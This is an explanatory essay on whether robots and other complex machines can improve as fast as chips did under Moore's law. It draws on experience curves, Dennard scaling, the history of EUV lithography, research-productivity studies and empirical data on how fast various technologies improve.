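# Does Moore's-law-style progress apply to robots and other complex machines?

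## What does it mean to say that machines will improve as chips did?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little added cost. Transistors are the tiny electrical switches that make up processors and memories. The number on a chip grew more than ten-million-fold in less than fifty years. This growth is so well known that it has become the usual model for forecasts about other hardware, including robots. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, based his forecasts of robots' abilities largely on the growth of computing power.

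Unlike a chip, a robot combines mechanical, electrical, software and materials engineering in one body that acts in the world. Such machines, which include cars and aircraft, are complex embodied systems. A common objection to forecasts that they will improve as chips did is that fast, steady improvement happens in specialised fields such as chip miniaturisation, while combining many fields in one working machine is slow. Whether the objection is right depends a good deal on what "improve as chips did" means, and people who argue about it often mean different things by it.

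### Moore's law and the arithmetic of doubling

Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor when *Electronics* magazine asked him in 1965 to predict the next ten years. In "Cramming more components onto integrated circuits", which he described in 2015 as "a wild extrapolation", he observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He projected the trend to 1975, when a quarter of a square inch of silicon would hold about 65,000 components. He based his count on the chip with the lowest cost per component, not the densest chip that anyone could make. In 1975 he revised the forecast to doubling every year until about 1980 and about every two years after that, and the slower rate is the one people remember.

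Exponential improvement is improvement by a roughly constant percentage each year, whatever the percentage, so a savings account that earns 3% a year grows exponentially. In everyday speech "exponential" just means "very fast", which causes a fair amount of confusion. A quantity that grows by a fraction r each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. Doubling every two years therefore requires growth of about 41% a year, while a quantity growing at 7% a year takes about ten years to double.

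| Improvement per year | Doubling time | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.8 times |
| 7% | 10 years | 3.9 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 38 times |
| 41% | 2 years | about 1,000 times |

The improvement rate, k, is the yearly growth rate of some measure of performance per unit of cost, mass or volume. Researchers often state it as a continuous rate, which turns 41% a year into k = 0.35 and 7% a year into k = 0.07. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential improvement is a straight line with slope k, so the line is nearly flat when k is small.

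### The experience curve

Wright's law, or the experience curve, is older than Moore's law and ties improvement to production rather than to the passage of time, which did not itself make chips better. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, based on aeroplane manufacturing, that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is the total number of units that all manufacturers have ever made. The fraction of the old cost that remains after a doubling is called the progress ratio, so a product whose cost falls by a fifth has a progress ratio of 80%.

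Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, put the two laws side by side. With y for the cost of one unit, t for time and x for cumulative production:

- Moore's law, in its general form: y = B e^(−mt)
- Wright's law: y = B x^(−w)

Here m is the yearly rate of cost decline, w is the strength of learning and B is a constant. In Moore's formula, cost depends only on time, while in Wright's it depends on cumulative production. Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two coincide if cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = A e^(gt), a result now called Sahal's identity. Solving for time gives t = ln(x/A)/g, and substituting this into Moore's formula gives y = B (x/A)^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g.

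For a machine with a progress ratio of 80%, w is about 0.32. If cumulative production doubles every two years, g is 0.35 and m is 0.11. The cost then falls by almost 11% a year and halves about every six years, so someone who plotted cost against time, without production figures, would see a Moore-type law. If the progress ratio stays at 80% but cumulative production doubles only every ten years, the cost falls by about 2% a year and takes 31 years to halve. A machine that sells slowly therefore gets cheaper slowly, even if its makers learn as much from each unit as other makers do. To halve this machine's cost every two years, its makers would have to double cumulative production roughly every eight months, which means nearly tripling it every year.

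Nagy and colleagues tested the laws on 62 technologies by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, forecast the later costs and measured the error. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind for the reason Sahal had given. In almost every case, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured values of w were close to m/g. Few of the technologies had a large fall in output, so the data provide little evidence about what happens to costs when production stalls. If cumulative production drives improvement, as Wright thought, a large buyer can speed up the improvement of a new kind of robot by placing orders, but improvement will stop if orders dry up.

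### Three claims under one name

Somebody who says that machines will follow Moore's law may be making any of these claims:

- Complex machines improve exponentially, at some steady percentage.
- They improve about as fast as chips did.
- Their rate of improvement itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Moore's law is an example of growth at a constant percentage, so it doesn't support the idea that the percentage itself rises. Moore lowered his own estimate from 100% a year to 41%, and microprocessor designers report that the industry has fallen somewhat below that since about 2010.

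The evidence for steady exponential improvement outside electronics is rather good. In data from Nagy and colleagues, beer production and offshore gas pipelines fit the general form of Moore's law, but they improve more slowly than information technology. Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates, who called exponential improvement rare and said that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model", and they disagree only with the claim that it is rare. The growth rates that Vaclav Smil has collected for crops, lighting and power generation also show steady improvement at a slower rate than in information technology.

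The sample does not settle the question for robots, though. The database includes only technologies that kept the same functional unit throughout the period and had at least ten years of data without a gap. A kilogram of aluminium or refined sugar easily meets the first requirement, but a robot does not, because one made in 2025 is hardly the same good as one made in 1995. The series are also short, between 10 and 39 years, and an exponential fits some of them very well and others rather poorly. None of this is evidence against steady improvement in complex machines, but researchers have to measure them separately and decide what to measure.

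### What exactly improves?

Improvement in machines could refer to at least four quantities: the performance of a component, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram; the cost of the whole system; its development time, from the first drawings to a product customers can buy; or the range of things the machine can do. A forecast that starts from one of these and ends with another needs an argument connecting the two.

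Suppose a robot costs $50,000, including $10,000 for its computing hardware. If the price of that hardware halves every two years for a decade and nothing else changes, the hardware will cost about $300 and the robot about $40,300. The robot's price will have fallen by only about 2% a year, even though its computing hardware kept pace with Moore's law. The better chips may well make the robot more capable, which the price doesn't measure.

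Capability is the hardest of the four to put on a graph, because the choice of scale can determine how fast progress appears. If a robot that used to complete a task in 90% of attempts now completes it in 99%, its success rate has risen by a tenth, while its failure rate has fallen by 90%, from 10% to 1%. Neither figure shows whether the robot can do the task in a new setting, such as an unfamiliar kitchen.

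Chips had a mild form of this problem. Moore counted components, while the popular version of his law, in which computers double in performance every 18 months, goes back to a separate forecast by his Intel colleague David House. The gap between the two was small because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. There is no reason to expect the four measures to track each other as closely for machines that move.

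### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil makes the boldest of the three claims, that the rate of improvement itself rises. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as an evolutionary process in which each generation of tools helps to make the next. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines on a logarithmic scale and found that the line bent upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

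In Kurzweil's account, Moore's law is the latest of five computing paradigms, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each paradigm follows an S-curve of slow growth, fast growth and then a plateau, and a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and the growth of computing to continue without it. The objection that every exponential trend reaches a limit therefore doesn't by itself contradict him, because he accepts that each single technology has one.

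Kurzweil explains the growth with a small model, in which V is computing power per dollar and W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. V is proportional to W, because engineers who know more build better computers. W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help engineers learn how to build them. So W grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computing also rises exponentially and adds to the flow of knowledge, the growth rate itself rises, which he calls double exponential growth.

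Computers have this feedback loop because they are used to design better computers. Most machines, such as lorries, are of little use in designing their successors, so the feedback has to come from outside, through simulation and design software. Its strength depends on how much of the work of improving the machine is computation rather than tooling, testing and waiting for parts to wear out. The model does not account for these factors.

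Kurzweil writes that the law "applies to all of technology", but the precise measurements he has in mind are of information-based technologies. Besides computing, he lists DNA sequencing, memory, communications, the Internet and miniaturisation, but no cars, aircraft or robots. Miniaturisation is the closest of these to machinery. He estimates that both mechanical and electronic technology shrink by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, which halves the length of a part about every four years. From trends like this he forecast that robots the size of blood cells, able to travel through the capillaries of the brain and scan it, would be viable by 2030. But the size of parts is a component measure, and a machine's price or development time can't be inferred from it.

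In a 2006 interview with the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity, Kurzweil said that technology in general was accelerating rapidly and that information technology in particular was doubling its power every year. The yearly doubling is therefore a claim about information technology, and his claims about everything else are much less precise. Even within computing, the rising rate is hard to reconcile with later reports from the industry. The curve he fitted to his 49 machines implies a doubling time of about eleven months by 2025, while chip designers were describing a slowdown from about 2010. The comparison is imperfect, since Kurzweil tracks calculations per dollar and the designers were speaking of semiconductor advances more broadly, but the two trends go in opposite directions.

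### Was computer hardware the exception?

Fifteen years before Kurzweil's essay, a computer scientist had looked at the same progress and drawn nearly the opposite lesson. Fred Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, wanted to explain why programming was not getting cheaper the way computers were. The anomaly, he wrote, was not slow software but "that computer hardware progress is so fast". No other technology since civilisation began had gained six orders of magnitude in price-performance in 30 years. (That works out at a doubling every eighteen months.)

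He also attributed the gains to the change of computer manufacture "from an assembly industry into a process industry". In an assembly industry, workers join separate parts, each of which adds cost and may not fit. In a process industry, a plant puts material through a series of treatments that produce a whole circuit with its connections already in place. This distinction bears directly on robots, which manufacturers still assemble from motors, gears, bearings and cables.

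The rest of the essay concerns software, and its arguments do not all work equally well against optimism about machines. Fred Brooks divides the difficulties of programming into accidental ones, such as clumsy languages and slow computers, and essential ones, which lie in the design itself. Unless accidental work takes up more than nine-tenths of all effort, he argues, eliminating it cannot bring a tenfold gain. The same arithmetic applies to the $50,000 robot and to any other product with several sources of cost. His argument from complexity does not carry over as easily. Software is exceptionally complex for its size, he says, because no two of its parts are alike, whereas in cars, buildings and computers "repeated elements abound". A robot has the difficulty he describes mainly in the program that controls it.

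Kurzweil and Fred Brooks disagree about whether computing is a special case. Nagy and colleagues found steady exponential improvement well outside electronics, which supports Kurzweil on the shape of the curve. Their findings favor Brooks on the speed of improvement. The hindcasts don't support the idea that the rate itself rises, because the formula they tested has a constant rate.

### The complexity brake

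The most often repeated objection to Kurzweil comes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*Technology Review*, 2011), they dispute his forecast that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence by about 2045. They argue that a "complexity brake" slows science. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complicated theories, so their understanding advances more slowly. Allen and Greaves add that discoveries come irregularly, citing neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research. This history, they write, does not support the "Moore's Law-style acceleration" that Kurzweil's schedule requires. The phrase is slightly inaccurate, since the percentage growth rate in Moore's law does not increase.

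AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument step by step. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. No premise concerns motors, materials or manufacture. Their only example involving a large machine is fusion, which they also discuss as a matter of scientific discovery. AI Impacts fairly objects that the case is purely qualitative, and that "slow, with far to go" does not show that a field will miss a particular date. Since then, AI developers have got a long way by training networks on large amounts of data, without the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

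Kurzweil opened his reply, *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), by complaining that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which he had written to answer such objections, among them that software is "stuck in the mud" and that the brain is too complicated. He argued that the human genome, which carries the brain's initial design, compresses to about 50 million bytes, so most of the brain's apparent complexity must come from repetition. He had already addressed slow beginnings in the 2001 essay, using the example of the human genome project. Critics had calculated that the project would take thousands of years at the scanning speed of the day, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

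All of this is about brains and programs. The complexity brake describes people trying to understand something that nobody designed, but a robot's engineers have its drawings. Using the brake to argue against forecasts of cheap, capable robots therefore requires a different mechanism. If complexity slows the engineers down, it is more likely because changing one part forces changes to others.

### Exponentialism

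Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is the critic with the most experience of building robots. In "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI", a September 2017 essay on his website, he calls it "exponentialism" to assume that an exponential trend will continue because it has so far. His example is Apple's iPod music player. The storage that $400 would buy in an iPod doubled about once a year, reaching 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have meant about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. A trend can end because engineers reach a physical limit or because buyers have as much as they need, which happens early with storage in a music player.

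His main target is forecasts about AI. He argued that deep learning's success was an isolated event that followed thirty years of work, so it gave no reason to expect similar gains at regular intervals. His comments on exponentials therefore apply mainly to computing and software, and to robots only as a general caution about extending curves. They are an argument against careless extrapolation more than against exponential improvement itself, since the iPod's storage did keep doubling for several years.

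The same essay also argues that new robots spread far more slowly than new software, because hardware is expensive and its owners keep it in service for decades. This could be true however fast robots improve. A manufacturer might release a model that is 20% better every year while its customers keep running the machines they bought fifteen years ago.

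## Was Moore's law the work of one specialised discipline?

Moore's law depended on engineers from a great many fields, and the industry needed far more of them each decade to keep the trend going. This weakens one objection to chip-like forecasts for robots, which is that chips improved so fast because miniaturisation is a narrow speciality. The objection is partly right, because for about three decades making transistors smaller also made chips faster, cheaper and less energy-hungry per operation, with few trade-offs.

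### What engineers gained by shrinking the transistor

Modern chips use MOS (metal–oxide–semiconductor) transistors. In each one, the voltage on a terminal called the gate switches a current on or off, and a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon underneath. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers reduce every dimension of such a transistor, and every voltage in it, by the same factor. The typical factor was 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), which shrinks each length to about 0.7 of what it was. The arithmetic then runs as follows:

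- Each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its old area. Twice as many fit on a chip of the same size, which costs about the same to make, so the cost per transistor halves.
- Each transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip can run 1.4 times as fast.
- The energy of one switching event is proportional to the capacitance (the charge that the wiring holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Shorter wires cut the capacitance to 0.7, and the squared voltage falls to about half, so the energy falls to about 0.35.
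- Power per square millimetre is the number of transistors times their speed times the energy of each switch. That is 2 × 1.4 × 0.35, or about 1, so it does not change.

The other results would have been of little use without the last one, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt if each generation gave off more heat per square millimetre. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) therefore describes the Dennard scaling rules as necessary, though not sufficient, for the law to last for decades. Engineers in other fields can seldom improve one property without worsening another. A robot with a stronger motor, for example, is usually heavier and drains its battery sooner.

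The industry never followed the rules exactly. According to Horowitz, Alon and colleagues in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, chipmakers held the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, which they could do because they had switched to a type of circuit that used less power. Designers also doubled clock frequency with each generation. Shrinking alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.4, and the rest came from better circuits and from deeper pipelines, which split each instruction into more and shorter steps. As a result, power density rose thirtyfold. In 1975 Moore credited progress not only to shrinking but also to larger chips with fewer defects and to what he called "circuit and device cleverness".

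### The end of Dennard scaling

A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. This leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. How steeply it grows depends on the thermal voltage, kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and q the charge of an electron. The thermal voltage is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, however small the transistor. Below a certain threshold, leakage wastes more power than the lower supply voltage saves. But if the threshold stays fixed, lowering the supply voltage makes the chip slower. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s.

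Dennard came to much the same view of his own rules. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, placed the limit at the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. They added a second obstacle: the gate insulator had become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. They then reworked the rules for a voltage that no longer falls. For a shrink to 0.7, the two sets of rules compare like this:

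| Quantity | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2 times | 2 times |
| Speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Energy per operation | 0.35 times | 0.7 times |
| Power per area | unchanged | 2 times |

After two generations at a fixed voltage, a chip has to get rid of four times as much heat per square millimetre. Designers responded by limiting clock speeds. Rising clock speeds had been the main reason processors got faster from the mid-1980s until about the end of 2004. After that, designers used the extra transistors to build several processors side by side, which helps only with work that programmers can split up. Energy efficiency also improved more slowly. By Jonathan Koomey's measurements, the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years for half a century, but after 2000 each doubling took about 2.6 years.

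The number of transistors on a chip kept rising throughout this period. In 2004, someone extrapolating from past trends would have predicted transistor counts well for years but been badly wrong about clock speed.

### The machines that print chips

In lithography, chipmakers print the pattern of a circuit by projecting light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer features. In 1984, when the Dutch company ASML started making lithography machines, the industry used light of 436 nanometres. ASML's newest machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5 nanometres, and no other company makes EUV machines.

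An EUV machine is a complex embodied system. To produce the light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each one twice, and turns them into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and the engineers had to find materials that would not give off gas and contaminate it. The German company Zeiss makes the optics. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* describes magnetically levitating tables that accelerate a wafer at up to 7 g, and sensors that measure position 20,000 times a second to within 60 picometres, which is less than the width of a silicon atom.

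According to *Supply chain geometry*, part of an online book on the chip industry, one ASML machine contains roughly 100,000 parts. ASML makes about 15% of them and buys the rest from 5,100 suppliers. The parts depend on each other. For example, a more powerful light source produces more heat, which can shift an optical component and spoil the alignment, according to the technology news site Silicon Canals. Engineers who improve the light source may therefore have to rework the optics and the cooling too.

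Development was slow, which fits the objection. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), a history that ASML published, the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. ASML started its own programme in 1997, shipped prototypes in 2006 and delivered a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010. The first commercial product with an EUV-printed chip, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019. Jos Benschop, who set up the programme, had once predicted volume production for 2006, thirteen years too early. ASML puts its spending on EUV research at more than €6 billion over 17 years (*EUV lithography systems*).

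Much of the delay came after the machine already worked. Customers needed it to process about 125 wafers an hour, which required a 250-watt light source, and ASML's engineers fell far behind their own schedule for it. Chipmakers also had to develop new light-sensitive coatings, pattern plates and design software, and Hofman quotes Benschop on the "constant feedback process" between them. Progress since then has been respectable but much slower than in chips. ASML had its 250-watt source by 2018 at the latest and demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025, according to its *Our business strategy*. That is growth of at most about 22% a year, although two data points do not establish a trend.

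The history of EUV shows that chipmaking was never a single discipline, but it supports the objection that combining disciplines is slow. Joining optics, plasma physics, mechanics and software in one machine took more than thirty years. The delay did not stop Moore's law, because chipmakers kept shrinking features with older machines that use deep-ultraviolet light.

The cost did not stop it either, because chipmakers can spread that cost over an enormous output. Suppose a machine costs $200 million and exposes 125 wafers an hour, day and night, for five years. It will make about 5.5 million exposures, at about $37 each, and each exposure prints almost a hundred copies of a pattern that may contain billions of transistors. Real machines stop for maintenance and need power and staff, and a wafer goes through many exposures, but the cost per transistor would still be tiny. Fred Brooks saw this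 advantage in a process industry, and robot makers do not have it.

### How much research each doubling takes

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the research effort behind Moore's law. They treated a technology's growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. For the growth rate, they used the steady 35% a year of Moore's law. To count the researchers, they divided the main semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired.

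"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. The research effort had to grow by nearly 7% a year to keep density growing at that rate. With only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, each as productive as researchers are now, the industry would double density about every 36 years.

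The comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on an earlier version of the paper disputes the word "harder". Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, a more than 30-million-fold increase. The comment questions why the step from 32 million to 64 million should take as few people as the step from one to two. It adds that exponential growth is not the natural baseline just because it is an easy model to write down.

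This is a fair criticism of the wording. If one counts the density each researcher adds instead of the percentage, researchers have become nearly two million times more productive. But the criticism doesn't weaken the finding that matters for robots, and if anything strengthens it. On either reading, sustaining a constant percentage took increasing research effort, so a forecaster who expects robots to improve by a constant percentage should ask who will pay for an effort that may have to keep growing.

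### Roadmaps and a growing market

Customers paid for progress in the chip industry. Each generation of chips needed a new and more expensive factory, and the cost of the main manufacturing tools doubled about every four years. Chipmakers could afford this because better and cheaper chips found new uses, first in computers and later in phones and many other products, and the larger sales paid for the next generation. Chipmakers sometimes funded their suppliers' research directly. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC agreed to contribute to ASML's work on EUV for five years, in return for shares in the company. The US Department of Energy had earlier funded much of the American research on EUV.

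Thousands of companies had to finish their parts of the job at the same time, and money alone would not have made that happen. A new lithography machine is of little use until other firms have the coatings and design software to go with it, and those firms will not invest unless they expect the machine to arrive. The industry therefore treated Moore's law as a target. Companies used it to plan research years ahead, and joint roadmaps set out what each generation would require. In 2001 the roadmaps projected several more generations. Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling, because each firm aimed to be ready when it expected the others to be.

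A shared roadmap can stop firms from waiting for one another, but it can't solve their technical problems. ASML missed the roadmap for its light source for years because it struggled to make the tin plasma bright enough, and its customers were openly angry.

### Moore's law in 2026

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, said it was alive. Recent figures on density and cost support Huang's view.

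TSMC scheduled its N2 process for volume production in late 2025 and plans the next full generation, A14, for 2028, according to DQ India's *TSMC unveils next-gen A14 Process at North America Tech Symposium*. The company expects A14 to fit 20% to 23% more transistors into the same area, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* reports, and to run 10% to 15% faster at the same power or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. Over about three years, that is a density gain of 6% or 7% a year, a rate that would double density in ten or eleven years. The smaller steps between full generations add little. A13, which TSMC plans for 2029, reduces chip area by 6% compared with A14, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*, and a refinement of N2 called N2U raises density by only 2% to 3%, according to figures TSMC (2026) gave at its April symposium.

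These are one company's figures for logic circuits. They understate the growth in transistors per product, because manufacturers can also stack chips or put several in one package. But stacking does not make each transistor cheaper the way shrinking did.

The cost per transistor may even be rising. TSMC does not publish its prices, but *Memory chips are now more expensive than compute chips* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) gives an analyst's estimates, based on media leaks, of $20,000 for a wafer on the older N3 process and $30,000 for one on N2. At those prices, density would have had to rise by half to keep the cost per transistor level. If N2 was about as large a step as A14 will be, the cost per transistor rose by more than a fifth. The estimates ignore defects and the discounts that large customers negotiate, so the exact figure means little, but the cost is clearly not halving every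 two years.

Progress in computing per dollar is harder to attribute to one discipline, since it depends on design as well as on transistors. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out that changes to algorithms and architecture, including specialised hardware, can cut the energy a task needs by orders of magnitude, more than any other method. Designers of AI chips have relied heavily on such specialisation, so computing for a particular purpose can keep getting cheaper even when transistors do not. Memory, however, is currently making computing more expensive, because demand from AI companies has driven its price to record highs. A forecast that a robot's computer will halve in price every two years can no longer be based on shrinking transistors.

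### One variable and a great deal of effort

A single discipline is the weakest of the possible explanations for what made chips special. The physics of the transistor explains more, at least up to the mid-2000s. Shrinking transistors improved nearly everything that customers cared about, so specialists in optics, chemistry and mechanics could all work towards that one goal. It also helped that chip designers could divide a circuit into modules and work on them separately. After the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors improved speed and power use much less, and rising effort explains more of the progress that followed, though even that effort has not kept density doubling every two years.

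The objection is therefore stronger if it is based on what engineers can shrink rather than on how many fields they combine. A transistor doesn't need to be a particular size to work as a switch, and it still works at a thousandth of its former length. A robot that loads a dishwasher has to reach the shelves and lift the plates, so its makers cannot halve the length of its arms every few years, and they have to improve its motors, batteries, hands and software separately.

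## How fast do technologies other than chips improve?

Most technologies improve by a roughly steady percentage each year, but more than half of them improve no more than about a third as fast as chips. This supports people who doubt that robots will improve as chips did. Their usual reason, that combining engineering fields is slow, does not fit the evidence well, because some of the slowest technologies have hardly any parts and at least two kinds of complicated machine have improved as fast as chips.

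### Forecasts and their errors

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas in their hindcasts, including Moore's and Wright's. In one of the others, cost depends only on how much the industry produces in the current year. It forecast worse than the rest over short horizons, which suggests that manufacturers learn from past production as well as saving money through scale. Another formula, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but gave such erratic forecasts that the researchers dropped it.

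The differences between the remaining formulas were small compared with the errors they all made. The general form of Moore's law, applied to data on solar electricity up to 2009, forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

The ranges widen quickly because shocks to costs tend to last. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore replaced the fixed trend line with a random walk with drift, in which each year's change starts from wherever the cost has got to:

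y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock of typical size K. If a forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is K²(τ + τ²/m). The first term comes from accumulated shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it grows with the square of the horizon because the forecast error from a wrong slope grows in proportion to the horizon.

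Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 hindcasts of costs for 53 technologies, each using six years of data to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. Once the model allowed for this, it matched the errors well. Beyond about eleven years, costs tended to fall a little less than forecast, though fewer technologies could be tested that far ahead.

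Solar modules show how uncertain even a strong trend is. Their price fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, to $0.82 per watt, and the decline from 1980 on was about 10% a year. With K = 0.15 and 33 past yearly changes, the model's middle forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents per watt, with a 95% range from 2 cents to about $1.13. Farmer and Lafond estimate about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

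Shocks are larger relative to yearly progress in slow technologies. Across the sample, the typical shock K was roughly 0.02 + 0.76k, where k is the yearly rate of progress, so a typical shock exceeds a year's progress at k = 0.03 but not at k = 0.35. By the same model, a forecaster with fifteen past yearly changes for each technology would give the slow one about a one in ten chance of being no cheaper after ten years, and the fast one about one in eighty. Ten years without a fall in cost are therefore weak evidence that a slow technology's trend has ended.

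Technologies sometimes stop improving for long stretches. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) lists 18 plateaus in eleven data series, alongside 23 periods of progress that lasted 20 years on average. The researchers identified the plateaus by eye and did no statistical analysis, so we can't infer from the list how common plateaus are.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when a Moore's law forecast misses, the Wright's law forecast usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount.

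The sample also favours technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included crude oil, petrol, onshore gas pipelines, combined-cycle gas power and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. The price of coal, which they discuss separately, has fluctuated for 150 years without any long-term trend. The remaining 53 technologies therefore show that when a technology improves, it usually improves exponentially, but some technologies do not improve at all.

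Among the technologies that did improve, costs fell at continuous rates of 36% to 58% a year for computer hardware and 1% to 12% for chemicals. The few assembled machines in the sample fall within the range for chemicals: 8% for American cars, 4% for Danish wind turbines and 2% for electric cookers. Chemicals did not consistently improve faster than these machines, although on Fred Brooks's distinction they should have, because they come from process industries.

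### What researchers have measured

Cost per unit is a poor measure of progress for a product that keeps getting better, such as a television. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, measured performance instead. They divided technology into domains, each a set of artefacts that serve one function using one body of knowledge, such as batteries for storing energy. In all 28 domains, an exponential curve fitted performance over time well. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, report that the rates of improvement ranged from 3% to 65% a year.

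The underlying data are public. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, list each series with its measure and its fitted rate. A selection shows how varied they are:

| Technology | Measure of performance | Years covered | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication | data rate × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 65.1% |
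| MRI scanners | resolution per second per dollar | 1980–2006 | 47.5% |
| CT scanners | resolution per unit of scan time | 1971–2006 | 36.7% |
| Processors | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36.3% |
| Passenger aircraft | passengers × miles per hour | 1926–1975 | 12.2% |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7.0% |
| Combustion engines | power per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 5.7% |
| Permanent magnets | energy per volume | 1917–2008 | 4.8% |
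| Milling machines | power relative to size of error | 1939–2012 | 3.4% |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3.1% |
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 1.2% |

The percentages are continuous rates, so ten years at 7% multiplies performance by e^0.7, or about 2. Many of the rates are based on few observations. The 30 series have 398 data points in total, with only six each for MRI scanners and milling machines. The researchers also fitted the rates only to record-breaking values, so they describe the best machines built at the time, not the average ones in use.

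Improvement rates depend a good deal on what a machine produces. In the full list, nearly all the technologies that process, store or send information improved by more than 25% a year. Most of those that deliver force, energy or materials improved by less than 15%. The exceptions are LEDs, industrial 3D printers and lithography machines. The semiconductor industry makes LEDs and uses lithography machines. Robots belong to both groups, since they process information to apply force.

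Magee and colleagues also used these data to test whether effort or time better predicts performance. They measured effort by the number of patents, which gave a good fit in fewer than half of the domains. Performance kept growing exponentially even in domains where the number of patents did not. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across many designs, while the experience curve may suit a single design in one factory.

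Their conclusion weakens the hope that large orders will make robots improve faster, but doesn't rule it out, because patents don't measure production. The Second World War is a better test, since governments ordered weapons for military reasons and not because prices had fallen. A 2020 study by François Lafond and colleagues found that experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in the cost of American military products during the war.

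### Estimating rates from patents

Nobody has long performance records for most technologies. The 30 measured domains cover less than 15% of US patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) therefore estimates improvement rates for the rest from patents alone.

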